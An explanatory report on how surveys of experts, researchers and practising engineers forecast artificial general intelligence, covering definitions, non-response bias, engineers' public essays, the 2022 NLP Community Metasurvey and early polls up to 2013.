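# Surveys of expert opinion on AGI timelines, and the missing views of practising engineers

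## What is being asked, and of whom

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Nobody can measure in advance whether such a system is possible or when it will arrive, so researchers have collected opinions. For half a century they have polled conference audiences, emailed thousands of published AI researchers, run panels of forecasters and interviewed staff at the companies that train the largest models. Practising engineers, who are paid to build or run software and machine-learning systems, have had only a minor part in these studies, although they use AI tools every day.

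A result such as "an even chance by 2047" depends on how respondents interpreted the target, who received the question, and how many of them replied.

### One term, several definitions

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in an article on automated arms production that almost nobody noticed. A few years later Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind, proposed the same phrase as the title of a book by researchers who wanted to build machines with general ability. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, gives this history. The word "general" distinguished the idea from the narrow AI of the time, in which one program filtered spam and another played chess.

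Definitions of AGI could stay vague while every existing system fell far short of all of them. Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, argued in 2026 that this no longer works, because AI has improved so unevenly. Current systems are far better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, so AI may meet one definition years before it meets another. If it had improved smoothly, from the level of a schoolchild to that of a graduate, one system might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

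By OpenAI's definition, AGI is a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people can. Researchers at Google DeepMind compare machines with skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. In their scheme, as Benjamin Todd summarises it in *Do we already have AGI?*, a system that beats half of those adults is "competent AGI". François Chollet, who designs tests of machine reasoning, defines AGI as a system that efficiently learns skills outside its training data. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides that standard into ten abilities, following a psychological theory of human cognition, and scores OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%.

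One long-running survey avoids the term AGI. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the group AI Impacts runs among researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the wording from the 2023 round: HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is the point, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. They were also asked about the full automation of labour, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents put an even chance of HLMI at 2047 and of full automation at 2116, although the two sound almost like the same event. The gap is probably in large part a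 framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording and not its substance.

Both of those standards are high. An older survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, used the same abbreviation for a much lower one, a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. Even specialists confuse the two usages. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attach the older wording to the 2023 result in one passage of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND.

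Whether AGI is still in the future can depend on how it is defined. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that it arrived with the first large language models, because predicting text well already takes broad knowledge of the world. The journalist George Musser reports both this view and the opposite one, held by the AGI pioneer Joscha Bach, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet first. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. A test would not have settled the matter either. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive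 puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning between steps. The puzzles' makers warn that even a perfect score does not prove AGI.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds the less charitable explanation that definitions vary because the big companies circulate ones that suit their own plans. That may be so, but better definitions would not end the argument about dates. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

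### Four separate questions

People arguing about AGI tend to shift between four questions: whether it is feasible, when it will come, whether today's tools are useful, and whether AI is dangerous. The labels "skeptic" and "believer" make sense only for feasibility and timing. A skeptic thinks AGI is far off or infeasible, and a believer thinks it is near.

Even answers about feasibility can be misread, since someone may doubt that today's methods lead to AGI and still expect it from a method not yet invented. The scholarly society AAAI (2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research and received 475 answers, two-thirds of them from academics, according to Teun van der Weij's summary. The news site The Decoder reported that 76% thought scaling up existing systems was unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered only that route, so the 76% could include respondents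 who expect a new idea within five years and are not skeptical of AGI itself.

A forecaster has to specify which event is being dated. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capable system, probably inside the company that built it, from its spread into ordinary products and from its later measurable effects on jobs and productivity. The gaps between these stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the adoption of electricity, although software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

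People who agree that a model is useful today can still disagree about whether AGI is feasible and whether the model already qualifies. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed AGI when it was unfashionable, fully expects machines to surpass people and calls the human level "an arbitrary point". He told Musser that Astra does nothing he could not do alone, but that it works faster and so he gets more done. He also finds that it lacks a creative spark. He therefore believes AGI is feasible and is happy using the current model, but doubts that the model is AGI.

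A system well short of AGI could still do serious harm in cybersecurity or biology, as Sarma and colleagues note, so someone who doubts that AGI is near can be alarmed today. The same person can also be both hopeful and worried. In the 2023 ESPAI round, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

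### What each group is placed to know

An AI researcher is someone who publishes research on AI, at a university or in a company. Researchers understand the methods and have watched progress up close. But they are not trained forecasters, as Grace and colleagues say of their own respondents, and a specialist in one kind of algorithm may have a poor overview of the field. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes this last point and also doubts the researchers' specific numbers.

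Staff at the leading AI companies, including researchers and engineers, see models before release. 80,000 Hours judges that the leaders of these companies have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. These leaders also use their predictions to raise money.

Unlike the other groups, forecasters have a track record. Superforecasters are people whose past predictions, usually on geopolitical questions, have proved unusually accurate. It is uncertain whether that skill carries over from an election next year to an unprecedented technology decades away, and superforecasters often know little about AI. By contrast, 80,000 Hours suspects that the people who forecast AGI on the prediction site Metaculus were already unusually enthusiastic about AI.

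Practising engineers use AI models on old code bases and under deadlines, so they see which errors recur, how much checking the output needs, and whether the latest release changed either. Most of them have no access to unreleased models, and using a tool every day is not the same as studying long-run trends. Still, they have direct evidence of how AI performs at real work, but the usual summaries largely omit it. The 80,000 Hours review, for example, covers five groups (company leaders, published researchers, Metaculus users, superforecasters and a forecasting team called Samotsvety) and has nothing on engineers.

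The public can speak with authority about its own jobs, hopes and worries, but less so about what is technically feasible. Todd puts the share of the public who know what AGI stands for at 10%, and fewer specialists know than one would expect. In *My hobby*, the blogger nablatheta describes asking strangers at NeurIPS, the biggest gathering of AI researchers. According to the version on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), 63% of the 38 people asked knew. The sample is tiny, and a researcher can have views on human-level machines without recognising the abbreviation, but the result is a reason to define AGI in any questionnaire.

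### What would make a view credible

An opinion on AGI deserves more weight if its holder is technically competent, has recently used current systems, has no large stake in the answer, and offers a dated forecast that others can check. Recent use matters more here than in most fields. Sarma and colleagues count four companies that released major new models between 17 November and 11 December 2025, so a judgement formed that October was about superseded systems by Christmas.

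People who are competent with the models and have used them recently tend to have a stake in the forecast. Those with the earliest access to the strongest models are paid, often partly in shares, by the companies that sell them. An engineer elsewhere doesn't have that incentive, but a programmer's livelihood depends on whether programming is automated, and this could bias the forecast in either direction. Academics have a stake too. When Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, the largest group of answers (91) named computer and mathematical jobs. The question respondents skipped most often was about automating AI researchers. They may well be right about their own field, though self-interest would produce the same pattern. People with no stake often know little, so it is more realistic to ask respondents to disclose their interests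 than to expect them to be neutral.

Too few claims about AGI can be checked. Brockman's remark gives no criterion, so nobody could show it to be wrong. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI companies, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, did better when they listed ten quite different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Todd specifies both a target and a date, giving about a 25% chance that AI able to automate AI research will exist before 2029. But neither outcome would prove a single 25% forecast wrong. Judging a forecaster's accuracy requires a record of many such forecasts, and nobody has one for AGI itself.

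### From invitations to a percentage

A survey starts from a sampling frame, the list the organisers invite people from. AAPOR (2023), the American association of opinion researchers, ranks coverage, or how much of the target population the list includes, among the most important things to check. The frame for ESPAI in 2023 was everyone who had published at six AI venues the year before. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. Engineers who had never published at those venues could not be invited, and no comparable list of engineers exists.

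The response rate is the number of completed responses divided by the number of eligible people in the sample, according to AEA365, a blog for professional evaluators, which takes the definition from AAPOR. ESPAI had 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer differ in opinion from those who do not. A low response rate allows for this bias but does not prove it, and AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* warns that the rate alone cannot show whether there is any error, or how much. The median forecast is the middle answer when the answers are ordered from earliest to latest. If five people answer 2029, 2032, 2040, 2075 and "never", the median is 2040, and it would still be 2040 if "never" became 2041.

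How much room does a 15% response rate leave? Suppose 100 people receive an invitation, 15 reply, and 9 of the 15, or 60%, agree with some statement. If none of the 85 silent people agree, the share among all those invited is 9%. If all of them agree, it is 9 plus 85, or 94%. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, set out the general rule:

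share among all invited = (agreement among repliers × response rate) + (agreement among non-repliers × non-response rate)

A survey measures everything on the right-hand side except the agreement among non-repliers, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. The width of the resulting range equals the non-response rate, here 85 points, and inviting a million people would not shrink it. The usual margin of sampling error, which is under two points either way for 2,778 replies, does not include this uncertainty. Dominitz and Manski applied their method to a *New York Times* poll from the summer of 2024 with a response rate of 1.4%. The usual calculation gave Donald Trump 54.4% of the two-party vote, plus or minus 2.5 points. With no assumptions about non-repliers, the estimate became 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

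Few people would defend the extremes of such a range. But whatever narrows it has to come from knowledge about the silent, and the gain depends on how much of that there is:

| What is known about the 85% who did not reply | Agreement among all invited |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% to 94% |
| Between 30% and 70% of them agree | 34.5% to 68.5% |
| Their agreement is within 10 points of the repliers' 60% | 51.5% to 68.5% |

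A majority can be said to agree only on the last line. The most direct way to justify such a line is to get answers from some of the people who did not reply. Suppose the organisers picked 100 of them at random and pursued them, with phone calls or a larger payment, until 80 answered, and 40 of those 80 agreed. Then between 40 and 60 of the 100 agree, and the overall range narrows to between 43% and 60%, ignoring sampling error.

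Pollsters usually correct for non-response by weighting the replies so that each group counts in proportion to its true share of the population. This assumes that within each group, the people who replied think like those who did not. Dominitz and Manski show that weighting cannot reduce non-response bias at all without some knowledge of the people who did not reply.

Grace and colleagues took some precautions against response bias. They offered $50 for a survey of about 16 minutes and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that strong opinions would not affect who opened it. They then used public information to compare 369 people who had replied with 589 who had not. People working in industry replied at 61% of the base rate, and people with at least 1,000 citations at 69%. Among respondents, most such traits had little connection with the forecasts, which is evidence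 against a large bias. However, the comparison did not cover opinions, and the industry researchers who ignored the email may think differently from those who answered it.

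## The public argument among software engineers

Software engineers have argued about AI at length in public since 2024, and the best-known essays come from experienced programmers who know the tools. Most of these essays are about whether AI helps with programming. Few discuss whether AGI is feasible, and hardly any give a date. The claim that credible skeptics and believers are scarce among practising engineers is about half right, because competent engineers with recent experience and firm opinions are easy to find, but very few of them have made a checkable forecast.

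### Essays about tools

In June 2024 the Australian data consultant Nikhil Suresh published an essay whose title threatened to "piledrive" the next person who mentioned AI. A thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, *But We Will Realize Untold Efficiencies With Machine L-* (2024), reproduces parts of the essay and takes its title from one of the section headings. Suresh was angry with people who wanted to roll out AI inside companies. He was criticising a field he knew, since he has a background in data science, according to the podcast episode *Piledriving the GenAI Grift with Nikhil Suresh*.

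The best-known essay on the other side is Thomas Ptacek's "My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts", which Willison (2025) quoted and recommended on 2 June 2025. Ptacek wrote that some of the smartest people he knew thought AI was a fad like NFTs (digital collectibles), and that they were doing by hand, "out of spite", work that language models already did better. He responded to concerns about the quality of generated code by saying that programmers have always been responsible for what they merge into a product, whoever or whatever wrote it.

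"Skeptic" in Ptacek's title means someone who doubts that the tools are useful, so a reader could accept his whole argument and still think AGI is a century away. Ptacek may hold a similar view himself. In November 2025 Willison quoted him on writing agents, programs in which a language model calls other software, step by step, to finish a task. Ptacek said agents were the most surprising programming experience of his career because writing one was so easy, and added that he was not "awed by the magnitude of their powers".

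Simon Willison, whose blog is one of the most detailed public records of programming with language models, makes a similar argument. In January 2026 he warned developers that anyone who dismissed the tools was taking "a very real risk" with their future career (Willison, 2026). Some objections to the tools have even less to do with forecasting. Glyph argues in *Programming Isn't Special* that programmers are artists, and asks why they accept a technology that writers and musicians have fought.

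### Karpathy's ten years

Andrej Karpathy did give a date. He was a founding member of OpenAI and later led the computer vision team behind Tesla's Autopilot, so he is as much a researcher as an engineer. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that it would take about ten years to build an agent that one would hire in place of an employee or intern. He said existing agents were not intelligent enough, handled images and other media poorly, could not operate a computer properly, and did not remember what people told them. But he used two of them, Claude and Codex, every day and found them extremely impressive.

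Patel asked Karpathy why he had said ten years rather than one or fifty. Karpathy said he was relying on intuition, not a calculation. He had spent about 15 years in the field seeing how other people's predictions turned out, the remaining problems seemed tractable but difficult, and "it just feels like a decade to me". These reasons explain why he thought AGI was not imminent, but not why he chose ten years in particular.

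Many people heard the interview as an attack on the industry. Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, quotes a chief executive who wrote that if the interview did not pop the bubble, nothing would. Elon Musk was predicting AGI for that year or the next, and Sam Altman expected AI to surpass every human specialist by 2030, so Karpathy's date of 2035 sounded late. Karpathy replied that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI". The 2023 ESPAI respondents would have agreed with him, since they gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047. HLMI was a more demanding target than his, but compared with published researchers he was hardly a skeptic. The quarrel was also partly about the word "agent". Willison (2025), who had accepted 2025 as "the year of agents" the day before, noticed that Karpathy meant something closer to an employee.

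Within months Karpathy had changed his mind about coding agents. Fortune (2026) reports that until December 2025 he wrote about 80% of his code himself and delegated the rest. That month the proportions reversed, and by March he said he had hardly typed a line of code since. Willison (2026) quotes a February post in which Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

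Karpathy reversed his view of the agents' usefulness, but it is less clear whether he still holds his ten-year forecast, which his remarks about coding neither repeat nor withdraw. He praised the agents' coherence and persistence on long programming tasks, which addresses some of his complaints from October but not the one about memory. His forecast was also for an agent that could work as a general employee, and a working coding agent still falls short of that.

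In October, Karpathy was running his own education company, Eureka Labs. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to help start a team that uses the company's model Claude to speed up research on training, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). He had announced his change of mind months earlier, so the job probably doesn't explain it, but readers will need to consider his employer when they judge his next forecast.

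### Sanfilippo's changes of mind

Salvatore Sanfilippo created Redis, a widely used database, and blogs as antirez. In about April 2025 he opened a post by saying that AI had helped him with a program five minutes earlier and that it had so far "proven somewhat useless", which he did not see as a contradiction.

In a December 2025 post, antirez writes that it is "not impossible" that language models will lead to AGI without fundamentally new ideas, and that several quite different designs could probably get there. He ends by claiming that the fundamental challenge in AI for the next 20 years is to avoid extinction. He gives no date for AGI; the 20 years are the period in which he thinks the danger has to be managed.

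In January 2026 antirez wrote about programming itself in an essay called "Don't fall into the anti-AI hype". He had left his job in 2020 to write a novel about AI and automated work, but he had still expected programming to keep its old form for at least a few more years. He lists what changed his mind. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote a 700-line library in five minutes that ran only 15% slower than the standard software. It also tracked down intermittent failures in the Redis tests. Working from his design document, it took about 20 minutes to reproduce a change to Redis that had taken him weeks.

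This is good evidence of what a leading programmer could do with the tools that month, but weaker evidence about programmers in general. Sanfilippo chose the tasks, and he says that results depend on the kind of programming and that low-level systems work suits the models particularly well. Impressions of time saved also need checking, since developers in a trial by METR, which evaluates AI models, misjudged AI's effect on their speed. In his favour, Sanfilippo had reason to dislike his conclusion, as he wrote that he loves writing software line by line and does not want AI to succeed economically.

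He went further in an antirez post in July 2026. He still checked all the AI-generated code that went into Redis, out of respect for its users, but he called the checking mostly pointless. He argued that programmers should control the ideas and test the results, and that newer models will find more errors than he can. He had doubts only about young programmers, who may not yet be able to form a mental model of a system they have not written.

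His December remark about extinction prompted another developer, Congdon (2025), to say in *An Inconvenient Truth* that he broadly agreed but had been "hesitant to say this publicly". Congdon wrote that if someone had handed him Claude Code in 2015, he would probably have conceded that AGI had arrived. He also complained about people who say AI cannot do some task, watch it do the task a year later, and then name another it cannot do.

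| Engineer and date of statement | Main question | Date for AGI | Stake | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh, June 2024 | Usefulness, in companies | None | Director of a data consultancy | Still hostile to most of the AI sector |
| Ptacek, June 2025 | Usefulness, in programming | None | Works for Fly, a cloud-hosting company | Still favourable, without awe |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Timing | About 2035 | Own education company, then Anthropic | Reversed on coding agents |
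| Sanfilippo, December 2025 and January 2026 | Feasibility, danger and usefulness | None | Works on Redis, runs a YouTube channel about AI | More convinced by July 2026 |
| Congdon, December 2025 | Danger | None | Employed in the industry | No later statement known |
| Willison, January 2026 | Usefulness, in programming | None | Blog readership built largely on AI | Same view since at least June 2025 |

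Five of these six people wrote pieces that other programmers shared, and the sixth, Congdon, was responding to such writing. They are not a random sample, and a different selection could include more forecasts.

### Why there are so few forecasts

The simplest explanation is that engineers argue about the tools because they have to make decisions about them. A programmer can find out this week whether an agent fixes a bug, and may have to defend the answer to a manager. Their decisions at work don't depend on whether AGI arrives in 2032 or 2060. Readers seem to have similar priorities. The counter on Sanfilippo's site showed 536,743 views for the January essay on programming after 118 days, and 116,942 for the December post on AGI and extinction after 25 days. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but the January essay was the one other developers recommended. McQuaid (2026) used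 it to tell people who still called the tools useless that they had not understood how much had changed.

Bryan Cantrill and Adam Leventhal, engineers at the computer maker Oxide, are exceptions. They devoted a podcast episode to rebutting predictions of AI catastrophe, arguing from their engineering experience that the hardware and systems in such scenarios are incredibly hard to get right. Engineers are well placed to make this sort of argument, and it would be useful to have more of it from both sides.

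Fear may keep others quiet. Anil Dash, who according to Revolution.Social is a former chief executive of the software company Glitch and a board member of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, thinks that technical staff hold moderate views on AI and keep them to themselves. In *The Majority AI View* (2025), Dash writes that they worry anything short of enthusiasm will damage their careers, and that years of layoffs have made them more worried. The best testimony about this silence comes from a neighbouring occupation, the people who police harmful content online. Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* reports that they fear losing their jobs and then finding that no other company will hire them.

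But engineers describe pressure from several directions. The moderates Dash describes are afraid of seeming too critical of AI. Willison, by contrast, praised Sanfilippo as "brave enough" to defend AI before an audience of developers who mostly disliked it. Congdon hesitated to call AI dangerous. These are reports of fear and discomfort, not of employers forbidding anyone to discuss AGI. In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a public letter supporting an international effort to pace AI development. Fear could well explain why an ordinary engineer never starts a blog, but it does not explain why Suresh, Ptacek and Willison, who are plainly willing to argue in public, left AGI out of their arguments.

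Engineers can also leave the group because of what they believe about AGI. *Friends' AI warning changed Anthropic CEO's career* (IANS, 2026) recounts how a conversation with friends more than a decade ago persuaded Tom Brown to leave engineering for AI, where he joined OpenAI and then helped found Anthropic. An engineer who becomes convinced that AGI is near has an obvious reason to do the same. Outsiders then see that engineer as an insider with shares to protect, and the remaining engineers look more doubtful as a group, although none of them has changed their mind. Karpathy's move also fits this pattern, but nobody has counted how often it happens.

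Insiders do speak publicly, and some are frank about their position. Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund's meeting in October 2026 to expect significant, rapid change. Clark (2026) introduced the speech in his newsletter, *Import AI 477*, by writing that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI transforms the world beyond prediction. He described himself as both a narrator of events and one of the people causing them. Clark is not an engineer, but engineers at his company have the same conflict of interest when they talk about AGI.

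Suresh's experience suggests that moderate views attract fewer readers. In his later reply to Ptacek, Ludicity's *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI*, he says he has tried hard not to be just the man who hates AI, but people only want to talk to him about the one time he ranted about it. Karpathy told Patel that the problems were tractable, but the coverage reported that the bubble might burst. However, Dash's own site lists his defence of the moderate view among its most popular posts, which suggests that moderate views can find an audience, at least when the author sounds angry.

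Opinions also go out of date. Karpathy's judgement of coding agents lasted about two months. Wiblin, who presents a podcast for 80,000 Hours, recorded a video on why many experts had moved their AGI forecasts later. By the time he published it, opinion had shifted back towards earlier dates, though he found the new evidence of acceleration less decisive than it first looked. The programmer Jorge Manrubia (2025) used his old blog posts in *Back to the starting line* to trace how his view had changed from year to year.

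Some critics have not changed their views. In 1984 Today!'s *Episode 126*, an interview recorded after the essay had made him known, Suresh describes most of the AI sector as smoke and mirrors. Holding to that view may be reasonable, because better models do little to refute a complaint about how companies buy and sell AI. A claim that agents cannot do a job, however, may be proved wrong by the next release. Engineers who expect their forecasts to be wrong within months have a good reason not to publish them. People still quote Karpathy's October remarks, but a quotation without its date is nearly useless in this argument.

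The preference for practical questions explains more than the other factors do, because it applies even to people who write freely and have nothing to sell. The other factors probably affect who writes at all and whom people quote.

### Common but unsurveyed

Dash would disagree that sensible engineers are rare. He says "virtually 100%" of the technical people he talks to in the industry agree that language models are useful, that companies have absurdly oversold them and forced them on everyone, and that the hype makes it harder to find where they would help. He says these people want AI to be treated as a "normal technology". He describes the loud minority as billionaires and people hoping to become influencers.

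Dash relies on his own conversations but does not say how many he had, and people tend to know and confide in those who share their views. The opinion he reports is mainly about AI's usefulness and corporate behaviour. Someone who calls AI a normal technology probably doubts that AGI is close, but Dash did not ask for a date, and an engineer could dislike the hype and still expect AGI by 2040.

Some thoughtful engineers are not famous. In the blog post *Musings on the AI Apocalypse* (2025), a programmer who writes as The Incredible Holk recalls asking his wife in March of that year what they should do if all his skills became economically worthless in two to five years. He asked because he had just tried an agent that changed his opinion of AI programming. This is close to a dated forecast from a practising engineer, though he allowed that in ten years he might find the post naive and foolish.

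A handful of blogs can't show whether Holk or Dash's friends are typical. Finding out would require asking a defined group of people what they think and comparing their answers with what their colleagues assume they think. Researchers in one neighbouring field did this in 2022.

### The NLP Community Metasurvey

Natural language processing (NLP) is the study of how computers handle human language, and it produced the methods behind today's chatbots. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked people in the field whether they agreed with about 30 controversial statements (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). Respondents also estimated what share of their colleagues would agree. The organisers took the idea from surveys of philosophers. ChatGPT came out that November, so the answers are weak evidence of what NLP researchers think now.

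The target group was the 6,323 people with at least two papers in the previous three years at the venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society. The organisers advertised on Twitter, on mailing lists and at a conference in Dublin, wrote personally to senior authors, and promised to donate $10 to charity for each completed survey. They received 480 responses, of which 327 came from the target group, about 5% of it. All the results are based on those 327.

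The respondents to Michael and colleagues' survey were not practising engineers. Of them, 73% worked or studied in universities, 22% worked in industry, and 89% had jobs oriented towards publishing. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, while people from the Asia-Pacific region made up 8% of respondents but 26% of members. Over a third of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter, which Michael and colleagues suspect was one of the largest sources of bias.

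Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, with no neutral option. They could also say that a question was badly posed or that they knew too little to answer, and the percentages exclude those answers. The organisers deliberately did not define AGI and told respondents to use the term as they thought the field should.

On that basis, 58% agreed that understanding AGI and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% thought recent large models were significant steps towards AGI. Among those who considered AGI a priority, 74% saw such progress, compared with 37% of the rest. Neither question asked for a date, so someone who agreed with both might still have expected AGI in 2100.

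Of the respondents, 73% thought that automation through AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. And 36% found it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Agreement was higher among women (46%) and respondents from under-represented minorities (53%). Some who disagreed commented that they would have accepted a milder comparison than nuclear war, so the 36% probably understates how many were seriously worried. Of all respondents, 23% both agreed with the catastrophe statement and expected NLP research to do more good than harm.

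The predictions about colleagues went wrong mainly on other subjects:

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |

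The first line shows the largest gap in the survey. Researchers thought nearly half their colleagues believed scale would be enough, but about one in six did. A newcomer who judged the field by its public arguments would have mistaken this minority view for the view of about half the field.

The gap may partly reflect how the survey recorded predictions, so it does not prove that loud voices had misled everyone. Respondents predicted by choosing one of five bands, and the analysis counted each band as its midpoint. Someone with no idea would probably choose the middle band, 40% to 60%, which counts as 50%. If everyone did that, the average prediction would be 50% for every statement, and respondents would seem to overestimate support for any unpopular opinion. Michael and colleagues mention this drift towards the middle as a possible cause, alongside the way social media amplifies controversy.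 The averages in the table vary, so respondents were not merely guessing, but either way researchers had not learned from the public debate what their colleagues thought.

Only 5% of the target group replied, so the true share who believed in scaling could in principle lie anywhere from 1% to 96%. If enthusiasts for scale ignored the survey, the predictions may have been closer to the true share than the answers were.

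On the AGI statements, however, respondents expected a roughly even split and got one. People with no idea what others thought might also have guessed 50%. The survey is therefore not good evidence of a hidden consensus about AGI in either direction. It does give reason to be wary of any claim to know what a profession privately thinks, including Dash's. Respondents who were completely confident in their predictions had the largest average error, 20.9 percentage points, while those who were only slightly confident had the smallest, 18.5.

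## The first polls, from 1973 to 2013

The NLP survey at least defined its target population in advance. Most earlier polls of experts on human-level AI surveyed whoever was at a particular conference, so the results depend heavily on which conference it was.

### Michie's computer scientists

Donald Michie, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, published the oldest known poll on the subject in the *Nature* paper *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). He admitted that nobody had an objective basis for forecasting progress and that one could only "record samples of subjective opinion". In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked on machine intelligence or close to it estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with "intelligence at adult human level".

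*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the figures from Michie's graph as 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for 20, 19 for 50 and 25 for more than 50. It labels these as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are more likely to be head counts. If so, the median answer was 50 years, which meant 2022, and 40% expected a longer wait. Of Michie's respondents who answered a question on the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

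Early AI researchers have a reputation for wild optimism, and some deserved it. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, quoted by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Michie's respondents were more cautious. Grace (2015) notes in *Michie and overoptimism* that they predicted a longer median wait than respondents to almost every later survey. They seem to have had only five options, though, so someone who thought 35 years might have rounded up to 50. They also answered at a bad time for the field, the year the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do*.

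There is no record of how the 67 respondents came to take part, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes them as the audience of a lecture series at University College London, but Michie mentions those lectures only as the origin of his article.

### Polls at AGI conferences

Grace knew of no other survey on human-level AI from the next three decades. In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, to mark the anniversary of the 1956 workshop that launched the field. The audience, who voted by wireless handset, included every living participant in that workshop, many other prominent researchers and a group of graduate students. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results from the organisers. Of the 123 people who voted on when machines would simulate "learning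 and every other aspect of human intelligence", 41% chose more than 50 years away and 41% chose never.

Three years later Ben Goertzel and two colleagues surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers who wanted to build AGI directly. The median respondent gave an even chance that by 2040 AI would pass the Turing test, meaning that it could converse well enough to be taken for a human. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that even the most pessimistic respondents gave some of the milestones at least a 10% chance of being reached within a few decades.

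The difference in questions probably explains little of the gap between the two conferences. Passing for human in conversation is easier than simulating every aspect of intelligence, but the AGI-09 respondents expected Nobel-quality science by 2045, only five years after the Turing test. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* offers a simpler explanation, that people at such a conference are probably "highly selected for being optimistic". Fewer than one in five of the AI@50 voters expected success within 50 years, so Goertzel and colleagues were generous in writing that their results broadly agreed with that poll.

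The optimism at AGI-09 doesn't look like an attempt to attract funding. Most respondents thought that an extra $100 billion a year would make little difference to the dates, and several thought it would slow the work down, because scholars would turn to making money and to administration. The respondents were among the people most likely to receive the money, so they had an incentive to say it would help.

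Goertzel and the writer James Barrat polled the AGI-11 conference by email in 2011. Mills's *AGI-11 survey* reports that 60 people replied, out of more than 200 registrations. Nearly half expected AGI before 2030, and nearly 90% before 2100. Respondents could define AGI however they liked, so they may have been giving dates for quite different events.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom also surveyed 35 people at that year's Winter Intelligence Conference and got a median estimate of 2050. Philosophers, AI researchers and other academics gave similar answers, which suggests that a respondent's profession mattered less than the decision to attend. Sandberg, posting as Anders3 (2011), called it a small study of a self-selected group and said that people who answer such surveys seem to share "a fairly similar mental model".

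All these comparisons mix different questions and different years. In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues put the same questions to people at two general AI conferences and at a joint conference on human-level AI, which included the annual AGI meeting. Which conference people attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast, even after controlling for job, region and gender. People at the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates and were more certain of them. Engineers' median forecasts did not differ significantly from those of founders, the baseline for comparing jobs.

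### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

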